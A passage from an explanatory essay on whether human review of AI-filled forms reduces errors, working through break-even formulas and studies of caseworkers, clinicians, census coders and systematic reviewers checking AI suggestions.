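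A person can also refuse to go on using the system. This works even with a fairly low detection rate if the software makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it omits newborns from the household and the caseworker notices this in one case out of three. Over ten such applications, the chance that she notices at least once is:

1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98

This assumes that her chances of noticing an error are independent from one form to the next, which is optimistic, since whatever made her overlook the first baby may make her overlook the others. But she only has to notice the pattern once to start checking every hospital letter or tell her office to stop using the tool. This reply to Elish's objection fails if she lacks the authority to stop or a manager who will listen.

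The third reply is that the family needs someone to appeal to. The rights to human intervention in the GDPR and the UK Act provide for this. The person who hears the appeal has an easier task than the original reviewer because they can check a specific complaint, such as "we have three children, not two", against a birth certificate or hospital letter, instead of reviewing forty plausible fields. This is a good reason to have a person available after the decision, but it does little to justify a person at the submit button. An appeal also depends on the family finding out what went wrong, so the decision letter has to state the household size the office used.

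## When a review step lowers the number of errors

In the invented benefits application, the software made three mistakes in 36 suggestions. The caseworker caught one of them, the birth date, but also changed a correct value to a wrong one. Assuming she typed the right birth date, the form had three errors both before and after her review.

Whether a review step reduces errors depends on three rates:

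- e, the share of suggestions that are wrong;
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong suggestion and replaces it with the right value;
- f, the chance that the reviewer changes a right suggestion to a wrong value.

Here d is a little stricter than the detection rate, because it excludes failed corrections. A field is wrong at submission if the AI got it wrong and the reviewer didn't fix it, or if the AI got it right and the reviewer spoiled it. The residual error rate, r, is therefore:

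r = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a review, the rate would simply be e. Review helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, which means that ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

e > f / (d + f)

The caseworker caught one error in three and spoiled one correct value in 33, which gives a break-even error rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. Her software had exactly that error rate, so her review did not change the total number of errors.

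### The 40-field form

The table applies the formula to a form on which the software fills in all 40 fields. The rates are invented.

| Suggestions wrong (e) | Wrong ones fixed (d) | Right ones spoiled (f) | Break-even e | Errors per form before review | Errors per form after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1.38 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.2 | 0.18 |

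With the weaker software in the top row, the reviewer fixes one error per form on average and adds 0.38. With the better software and the same f, she fixes only 0.06 errors per form and adds about 0.4, because the software gets 199 values right for every one it gets wrong. If she spoils only one right value in 1,000, the review lowers the number of errors again, but only by one for every 50 forms, which takes about four hours of checking at five minutes a form.

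The formula counts all errors equally. An office might reasonably accept a few misspelled street names in exchange for catching one missing child.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition, equivalent to the same inequality, for a person and an AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone. They also give counts from seven clinical studies, which can be used to calculate e, d and f. In a study of knee MRI scans, a simulated AI was wrong 19.8% of the time. The radiologists corrected 66% of its errors but also turned 20% of its right answers into wrong ones, so the final error rate rose to 22.7%. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, the AI was wrong 27.1% of the time. The endoscopists corrected a smaller share of its errors, 42%, but turned only 5.5% of its right answers into wrong ones, so the error rate fell to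 19.8%.

The clinicians in these studies gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so they had an opinion to defend. Someone checking a birth date against a certificate should have a much lower f.

### Errors that gather in the hard fields

These calculations treat the fields as alike and independent, so a field's chance of being wrong does not affect the reviewer's chance of catching the error. In practice, the software probably makes most of its mistakes in fields that are also hard to check.

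Suppose 30 of the 40 fields are easy. The software gets 1% of them wrong, and the caseworker fixes 60% of those errors. The other ten, such as monthly income, need interpretation. The software gets 17% of them wrong, and she fixes only 20% of those errors. Averaged over all 40 fields, e is still 5% and d is still 50%, so with f at 1% the formula gives 1.38 remaining errors. The true figure is 1.86, because most of the errors are in the fields where she is worst at finding them.

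Errors can also come in groups. If the software confuses the two parents, it may misplace both employers and both incomes. Grouping alone doesn't change the average number of errors, but it changes how many forms have no errors. If errors were independent, about 25% of the reviewed forms in the table's top row would have none, compared with 13% before review. If errors came in groups, more forms would have none, and the rest would have more errors each. A reviewer who notices one misplaced employer may then check the other fields, which would raise d for the whole group.

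### Why reviewers catch a smaller share of rare errors

There are two reasons to expect d to fall as the software improves, so a single measurement, like the one Beck and colleagues made for emissions figures, may be too high for later versions.

People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

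*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more likely to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. People seem to want stronger evidence before they report something rare, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. For form checking, this suggests that f would fall along with d, which makes the bottom row of the table more plausible than the middle one. But reviewers also spoil values for other reasons, such as typing errors and outdated memories.

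The effect was stronger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. Few reviewers get that feedback, so Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for many real search jobs.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who often fixes swapped dates might still miss a rarer error, such as a newborn left off the form.

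Results from searching pictures may not carry over to forms, where an error may be invisible until the reviewer opens another document. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, the effect probably carries over, since people's minds also wander when they read forms.

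The other reason is that checking takes time, and a sensible reviewer spends less of it on software that is usually right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one later takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

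Above that threshold, a reviewer who minimises total time always stops checking at the point where 0.85% of drafts go out wrong. If better software cuts the share of drafts with an error from 20% to 2%, her best checking time drops from about 16 minutes to about four, and she catches 58% of errors instead of 96%, so just as many wrong drafts go out.

The result depends on whose time the office counts. If it counts only the 60 minutes its own staff spend on a missed error, and not the family's trouble, the threshold rises to 10%. A reviewer who followed the model would then send drafts unread even if one in twelve contained an error.

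Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers. When the reviewer knew the drafting AI's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

For some fields, such as monthly income, checking the AI's suggestion properly takes as long as working out the answer from scratch, so the suggestion saves the caseworker time mainly when she doesn't check it.

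### Checking with the answer in view

Statistical agencies were studying this kind of review decades before AI form filling. Their clerks convert written answers into codes, for example by assigning an industry number to a description of someone's workplace, and other clerks verify the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to verify them. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the original code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the verifier codes the same answer without seeing the original, and the agency compares the two codes. A caseworker who reviews a pre-filled form is doing dependent verification.

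Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent verifiers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged. In a sample from Sweden's 1965 census, the verifiers reduced the errors in an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, from 19 to 9, or by 53%. For industry, a much harder item, they reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by 34%. The low-prevalence effect alone would have made the reduction larger for industry, because the clerks had got 14.6% of the industry codes wrong but only 1.6% of the household codes. How hard a value is to check can evidently matter more than how rare the errors are.

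Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports that dependent verifiers at the US National Center for Health Statistics agreed with a wrong code up to 70% of the time, but almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. This is better evidence about f than the clinical studies offer, because the task is closer to form checking. Seeing the answer seems to make people reluctant to change it, so a dependent check removes fewer errors than hoped but rarely adds any. Harris also notes that dependent verification works better for items that need no judgement, such as sex, age and place of birth, than for medical codes.

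To check the household size independently, the caseworker would enter the number from the documents before seeing the software's figure. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, she is wrong 3% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.15% of cases. The drawback is that she has to fill in the field herself. Even independent checks miss some errors. In a study of cause-of-death coding that Harris cites, when three people independently chose the same code, it was still wrong 1.5% of the time.

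The errors that survive on a pre-filled form are also likely to be more systematic than ordinary human errors. One caseworker working by hand might forget a newborn, and another might count a cousin who has moved out. Lyberg notes that errors like these partly cancel out in statistical totals, while systematic ones can seriously distort them. Software that overlooks hospital letters would leave out newborn after newborn, and reviewers who saw a plausible number in the box would often let it stand. Families with new babies would then lose money as a group. (Cancelling out helps the county's statistics, of course, but not the individual family that gets too little.)

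Reviewers also tend to catch errors that look odd and miss those that look normal. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) randomly varied whether a simple coding mistake gave applicants for research jobs an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. Similarly, a person reviewing a form may miss an incorrect household size of four because the number looks normal.

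### AI alone, person alone, or both

Suppose the caseworker would get 3% of the fields wrong, or 1.2 errors per form, if she filled in the form by hand. In the top row of the table, her review cuts the software's errors from 2.0 to 1.38, which is still more than she would make by hand. In the middle row, she and the software together make 0.54 errors, less than half of what she would make alone but more than the 0.2 the software would make without her.

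An office deciding whether to adopt the tool should compare the person and the AI working together with the person alone. To decide whether the review is worth keeping for accuracy, it needs to compare the two together with the AI alone. A vendor's evidence that staff work better with the tool than without it doesn't show that the review helps, because the whole improvement might come from the software.

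Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had data for the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain. The knee MRI study shows the same pattern. Radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

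The effect of a review step depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier analysis by Vaccaro's team found that combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, and reduced it by 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was stronger. These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't predict the result for a benefits form. They do suggest that a review step could help with an older model but do harm with a newer one that is better at the task than the reviewer.

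If one party drafts and the other checks, there is a case for letting the more accurate one draft. Lyberg gives the example of two groups of clerks, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 20%, who each find half of the errors in the work they check. After checking, 10% of the codes are wrong if the weaker group drafts, compared with 5% if the stronger group does. Lyberg adds that managers resisted this arrangement, apparently for psychological reasons.

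### A simulation of food-assistance errors

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a review step for SNAP, the main US food assistance program. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. This rate is the total amount overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits.

In this simulation, a caseworker processes the application, the AI flags possible mistakes instead of filling in the form, and an experienced reviewer checks the flags before the state pays. The simulation uses government records in which auditors had already worked out the correct benefits. Its main assumptions are that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the case file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. The first and third assumptions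 put d at 64% for detectable errors.

Chohlas-Wood then varies the reviewers' success rate. The table shows how many of the 27 states and other jurisdictions at or above 6% would fall below that level. In the combined approach, reviewers also search cases without flags, starting with those a statistical model rates most likely to contain an error.

| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags only | AI flags and risk scores combined |
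|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Better reviewers therefore help modestly, but the kinds of error the AI can detect matter more. With AI flags alone, the number of jurisdictions below the threshold ranges from 14 under narrower assumptions about what the AI can detect to 27 under broader ones. If a family never mentioned a job, the file contains nothing for the AI to flag, so even a perfect reviewer can't use a flag to correct the missing income. Searching by risk score without AI flags gets 25 jurisdictions below the threshold, but at the median it costs about seven times as much as the combined approach.

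The simulation leaves out f. A false flag takes five minutes of the reviewer's time but never leads her to change a correct case, so the review can't increase the number of errors. This omission would be serious for a pre-filled form, but it matters less here because most flagged items are wrong. Of every 100 flags, 80 are real errors, and the reviewer corrects 64 of them. Even if she introduced an error on each of the 20 false flags, she would still remove 44 more errors than she added.

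## Experiments on checking values an AI has filled in

To measure how many wrong suggestions people catch, Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one value that an AI had supposedly found, such as 533 tonnes for a company's 2020 emissions in "Scope 3" (a category of emissions), and the participant had to say whether the value was correct. The wrong values imitated errors that language models had made on such tables in earlier work.

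The task is similar to checking one field of a form against one document, and in some ways easier. Participants saw the table on the same screen as the value, with a reminder of the rules below it, whereas a caseworker checking a household size first has to find the hospital letter. But participants had less at stake, since they earned £1.95 for the whole task and their answers didn't affect any family.

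Only seven of the ten tables counted towards the results, because the researchers used the first three to vary people's first impression of the AI. Four of the seven values were wrong, a much higher error rate than an office would accept in software it bought. People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be with a more accurate tool.

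Participants judged about two thirds of the values properly. They would have scored 43% by accepting every value and 57% by rejecting every value.

### Which errors people caught

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. The last column gives a similar mistake on a benefits form.

| Error in the suggested value | Share caught | Similar error on a benefits form |
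|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% | A birth year of 1987 entered as 1978 |
| Right number from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | About 77% | The father's employer in the mother's field |
| Number that breaks one of the rules | 31% | A lodger counted as a member of the household |

A person can catch the first two kinds of error by finding the right cell and comparing the values. To catch the third kind, the participant has to apply a rule, such as the one that a figure must cover the whole company, because the wrong number may be in the table under a heading that looks right. Eligibility questions often require applying a rule too. The program's rules determine whether a lodger belongs to the household or whether a one-off bonus counts as monthly income, and a reviewer can't find the answer in the family's documents alone.

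Not knowing a rule also led people to reject a correct value. The suggestion for BlackBerry was right, but participants had to know there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity to confirm it. Only 21% accepted it. Automation bias can't explain this, since the other 79% went against the AI. The 31% may likewise reflect ignorance of the rule more than excessive trust. A group that read the tables without suggestions would have helped separate these explanations, but Beck and colleagues couldn't include one, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

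An experienced caseworker knows the household rules and should do better than 31%, but a parent using the same software at home probably doesn't know them. With only ten tables, each rate comes from one table or a few, so the gap between 82% and 77% may not mean much, though the gap between 77% and 31% is harder to dismiss.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether such reviewers would improve a form. Suppose the four wrong values were one with altered digits, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one that broke a rule. The average detection rate (d) was then about 67%, and since overall accuracy was about two thirds, participants must also have rejected about a third of the correct values (f). At those rates, review reduces errors only if more than a third of the suggestions are wrong. Without the BlackBerry table, f falls to about 10% and the break-even error rate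 to about 13%. Even then, a form with 95% of its fields filled in correctly would have more errors after review.

Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table, regardless of whether the value was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Logging how long a reviewer looked at each field would therefore not have revealed which errors they missed. Participants who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors, after adjustment for other differences between participants, but they also rejected more correct values.

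### Typing the correction, first impressions and a bonus

Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra work made people reject fewer values. They let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's, at 68% against 66%, but accuracy did not differ between the groups in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

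The paper's abstract reports that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but it omits the fall in mistaken rejections. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the requirement made the review worse.

People may have rejected less to save themselves effort, as Beck and colleagues suggest. Looking for a replacement value may also have made some of them realise that the suggested one was right. Most forms require a replacement anyway, since the office needs a value in the field. Reducing mistaken rejections also matters more when most suggestions are correct than it did in this experiment, where most of the scored values were wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones the first group flags. That would remove the incentive to accept, but it might bring back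 the mistaken rejections.

The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven, although three mistakes in a row might be expected to make people more careful. Participants may already have had firm views about AI, or they may have judged each table separately. Three tables also give people very little experience of the AI, so the result may not apply to a caseworker who has seen the software get surnames right for six months.

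A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying, in which case it couldn't help those who didn't know the accounting rules.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the adjustments. Sceptics rejected more values, including correct ones, but were still more accurate overall. Part of their advantage may come from the design, because four values in seven were wrong, which favoured people who rejected more. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else, such as general carefulness, may explain the sceptics' results. Still, an office that asks for volunteers to try out an AI tool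 will probably get enthusiasts, who on this evidence are more likely to miss its errors.

### People who answer before they see the suggestion

In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) found much less deference to a machine. Their 51 participants, most of them in technical jobs, checked and completed small records modelled on the Canadian census. One record described a 35-year-old teacher whose education was missing. Participants chose the most likely level, then had the chance to change their answer after learning that an automated model recommended "high school". Five of the 51 switched to it.

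AbdElazim and colleagues had set 10% as a tolerable rate and found no statistical evidence that the true rate was higher. This doesn't show that the rate is low, because the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 21%. As many as one person in five might defer in this way.

The recommendation was also easy to resist, because a teacher with only a high school education is unusual and participants had already committed to an answer. The pathology experts, who had also answered first, gave up correct judgements at a similarly low rate. A caseworker who opens a form that is already filled in has no earlier answer of her own to defend. If the wrong value is also plausible, such as a household size of four, she has neither reason to resist it. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the much higher share of errors that people checking emissions figures missed.

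The same participants were more willing to follow a human expert. After learning which records an expert considered suspicious, 46 of them changed at least one decision, and 31 of those 46 moved towards the expert's view. The tasks differed too much for this comparison to show that people trust humans more than machines.

They also mistook valid data for errors. When asked to find suspicious records, 31 of the 51 flagged at least one that was unusual but valid, such as a software engineer earning $112,000 in Nunavut, in the far north of Canada. In another task, 29 flagged a valid entry with odd formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign. No AI had suggested these values, and the instruction to look for errors probably encouraged people to find some. Still, the result suggests that telling reviewers to be suspicious can burden families with unusual circumstances.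 If a caseworker thinks a correct income looks too high for someone's job, the family may have to prove it again.

When a volunteer's income was missing, 34 of the 51 preferred to leave it blank, although zero was a reasonable value. People may therefore not fill in fields that the software leaves empty if the form allows blanks.

### Data extraction for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and combines their results. The reviewers fill in a form for each study with details such as the number of patients and the outcome in each group. When a language model fills in the form first and a person checks it, the process closely resembles AI form filling. It is probably also the best case for human review, because the checkers are trained, they have the source open in front of them, and the form has written definitions.

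People make many mistakes when extracting data, even without AI. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites error rates from earlier research of 34–36% when one person works alone, 16–24% when a second person checks the first one's work, and 14–16% when two people extract the data independently.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison involving AI, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. In six systematic reviews already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 values, they compared data extraction by Anthropic's Claude, checked by a person, with a method carried out entirely by people. The table combines results from the paper and Gartlehner's slides on the same research. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

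| | AI draft checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| All incorrect values | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The method with AI was slightly more accurate and took a third less time. This is good evidence for adopting such a tool but much weaker evidence that the human check helps, because the study did not compare the checked results with Claude's unchecked output.

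After the check, fabricated data still made up 0.8% of all values, or about 75, and each of these had got past a trained person who had the paper to hand. An invented number has no matching passage in the paper, so the checker has to read enough to be sure that it isn't there. Missed data, the most common error in both methods, is hard to catch for the same reason. If the software enters "not reported", the checker can't confirm that by looking up a citation.

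The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the adjudicators went back to the publications only when the two methods disagreed and could have missed an error that both had made. They did not know which method had produced which value. The versions of Claude tested, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

Software often makes errors in the fields that people also find hard. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compares the output of an AI platform called ISLaR with the work of expert reviewers. For 61% of the platform's extraction errors, the human reviewers had also disagreed with each other. This supports the worry that errors are most common where human checking is least reliable. When two people extract the data separately, they can see which fields are hard because their answers differ, but a single caseworker with a pre-filled form doesn't get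 that warning.

### How much time the check takes

Before language models, checking a machine's draft saved little time. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* reports that correcting the output of ExaCT, a text-mining tool, took a median of 13.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 minutes to extract the same data by hand.

Several studies of language models report larger savings. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, measured 36 minutes per study by hand, compared with 27 seconds for the model and 13 minutes for a person to review its output. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the averages per article were about 240 minutes by hand, 64.5 minutes with AI and human verification, and 4.5 minutes with AI alone. Human verification thus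 took about an hour of the 64.5 minutes. In one of the six reviews in Gartlehner's slides, however, on nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the method with AI took longer, at 85 minutes per study compared with 60 for the human method.

A short review may mean that the draft was good or that the person barely checked it. A study has to measure accuracy after the review to tell which. Sercombe and colleagues compared the model's raw output with a human's answers and found agreement of about 90%, falling to 77.5% for statistical results. They did not report how accurate the output was after a person reviewed it.

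Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, measured time and accuracy in a small randomised trial. Five experienced reviewers in Japan completed 20 web forms about articles on mpox, nine with a summary written by OpenAI's o3 model and eleven without. The average time was 27.5 minutes with a summary and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 100% in both groups.

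That perfect score is limited evidence. One specialist judged whether each answer conveyed the intended meaning of the article, which is a looser test than comparing individual numbers. The summaries contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether the reviewers would have caught any. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article, so it might have missed information later in the text.

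*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports an even smaller test, in which two people extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected an AI's extraction for five others. They did better and worked faster with the AI, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Two planned studies may provide better evidence. In *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) plan a randomised trial. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a comparison on 100 medical trials with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers in this second study also plan to examine the model's output from before the human check, which could show how many of its errors the checker fixes, the figure missing from the earlier studies.

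### Two reviewers and one draft

Systematic reviewers often have two people extract the same data independently, and AI can weaken this safeguard. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which two reviewers check each form without seeing each other's entries, and a third person resolves any disagreements. But both reviewers see the AI's values, so they may start from the same mistake. If both accept it, the platform marks the field as "Agreed", and the third person has little reason to check it.

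At the detection rates for emissions figures, each reviewer would miss 23% of values taken from the wrong cell and 69% of errors that depend on a rule. If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 5% of the wrong-cell values and 48% of the rule-dependent errors. Adding a second reviewer would therefore reduce missed wrong-cell values by a much larger proportion. In practice the misses are probably related, so more errors would get through.

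Kosuri and colleagues also studied the errors of three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They examined 1,003 differences between the models' output and the data in published reviews, mostly in studies chosen because the models had done badly on them. About two thirds of the differences came from ambiguous definitions, different conventions or mistakes in the published data rather than from model errors. Of the 298 real errors, 138 were omissions. In the other 160, the model had used the wrong treatment group, time point, set of patients or total. Sercombe and colleagues found both kinds of error in an older model, which often answered "not specified" when the information was there and sometimes gave the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up.

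This list has no category for altered digits, the error that people checking emissions figures caught most often. Numbers from the wrong place are common, and people caught about 77% of those. The emissions experiment did not test omissions, so it gives no detection rate for errors like the missing newborn.

Some of these errors can be prevented before anyone reviews the form. On the EviStreams platform, an expert can attach hints, rules and examples to a field, such as a rule to give the number of patients analysed, not the number enrolled. Removing them usually made only a small difference, but on one complicated form about tests for oral cancer, Claude's score fell from 0.72 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a benefits office has a rule about lodgers, writing it into the definition of the household field may prevent more errors than asking a reviewer to remember it.

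## Experiments giving professionals wrong suggestions

The emissions experiment couldn't show how many mistakes the AI's suggestions caused, because every participant saw a suggestion. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) included a group that worked without any. It tested 125 staff of nonprofit organisations in California on the rules of SNAP, the food assistance program. Much like the caseworker in the invented example, these staff help families apply for benefits but don't decide who qualifies. They had about four years' experience on average.

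### Caseworkers and a chatbot of known accuracy

Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions about imaginary clients. In one question, a client aged 60 or over who receives Social Security wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid, but it would not be if the client were under 60 and not disabled. To make the test hard, Gosciak and colleagues based the questions on common mistakes that government audits had found in SNAP cases.

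A control group of 31 people saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot next to each one. The researchers had collected right and wrong answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each question, they and the auditors working with them chose the most helpful right answer and, where there was one, the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers control how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, and they randomly assigned participants to levels ranging from none to 21.

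The suggestions cited no policy documents, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so caseworkers could check the suggestions only against what they already knew.

| Suggestions | Participants | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Poor (53–73% right) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium (80–93% right) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
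| Good (96–100% right) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the poor suggestions helped, but caseworkers in every group scored lower on average using their own judgement than they would have by copying every suggestion. This fits the pattern Vaccaro's team found for tasks where the AI performs better than the person.

The suggestions didn't save time. The median was about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

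### How often a suggestion has to be right

In the study, 35 of the 89 questions came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. On those 35, caseworkers answered correctly 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and 18.5% with a wrong one.

When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, caseworkers got about 81 of every 100 answers wrong. Judging by the control group, around 62 of those would probably have been wrong anyway, because the caseworkers didn't know the rule. The wrong suggestions account for the other 19 or so.

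They also show how accurate the suggestions have to be before a caseworker is better off with them. If a share p of the suggestions is right, then:

accuracy with suggestions = p × 72.9% + (1 − p) × 18.5%

This equals the unaided 38% when:

p = (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5) ≈ 0.36

Suggestions therefore help on these questions, taken together, once they are right about 36% of the time. (The earlier break-even formula, f / (d + f), compares a reviewed form with the software's unreviewed output. This one compares a person who has suggestions with the same person working alone.)

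The results vary greatly with question difficulty. Gosciak and colleagues rated questions easy, medium or hard based on how well the control group did.

| Questions | Number | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Suggestions help if right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
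| All | 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, a right suggestion helps a caseworker a lot and a wrong one does little harm. On easy questions, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away about 45, so it takes more than four right suggestions to offset one wrong one.

On the easy questions, a caseworker using the chatbot can do worse than either would alone. If the chatbot were right 75% of the time, a caseworker who would also score 75% without it would score about 71.5% with it.

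The 81% figure is fragile because it comes from only four questions. About 30 of the 89 questions were easy, and only those four ever carried a wrong suggestion. The classification also somewhat exaggerates the control group's ability. A question counted as easy if the control participants who were given it did well, but there were at most 31 of them and often fewer, so some of their success will have been luck. If their true unaided accuracy was 70% rather than 75%, the break-even drops to 72%.

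Three other questions give a cleaner comparison, because every participant answered them and the researchers had chosen them in advance: one easy, one medium and one hard. Caseworkers got 58% right alone, 82% with a right suggestion and 25% with a wrong one, so 59% of suggestions would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well with them as alone. I would not trust any of these numbers to within ten points.

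 (The three are also among the 35 in the table.)

Inattention doesn't seem to be the main problem. Halfway through the test, the researchers inserted a question that only a careful reader would answer as instructed, and 37% of participants failed it. Those who passed were no better at resisting wrong suggestions on the four easy questions. They scored 79% alone and 24% with a wrong suggestion, and their break-even was about 86%.

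Most fields on a benefits form are easier than any of these questions. Suppose a caseworker copies surnames correctly 99% of the time by hand, 99.8% of the time when the software suggests the right one, and 50% of the time when it suggests a wrong one. At these invented rates, the software has to be right more than 98.4% of the time to improve the caseworker's accuracy. Software can easily reach that for surnames. Suggestions are more likely to reduce accuracy in fields that are easy for people but hard for software, such as a household count that should include a baby who appears only in a hospital letter.

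Nava's chatbot for caseworkers, which inspired the experiment, got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. Both figures are far above the break-even accuracy for hard questions and close to that for easy questions. But a chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on average, so Nava's wouldn't necessarily do harm there.

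Wrong suggestions were especially damaging on four questions where the correct answer depended on details about the client, such as age or disability. Caseworkers answered 33% of these correctly without a suggestion, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. The correct entry in a form field often depends on such details too. For example, whether a medical expense belongs on the form depends on a birth date several fields earlier, and a suggestion that ignores the birth date can still look complete.

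### The AI underreliance plateau

The good chatbots' suggestions were 11 points better than the medium chatbots', but the caseworkers who received them scored only three points higher. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people's performance stays below the quality of the suggestions they receive. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust.

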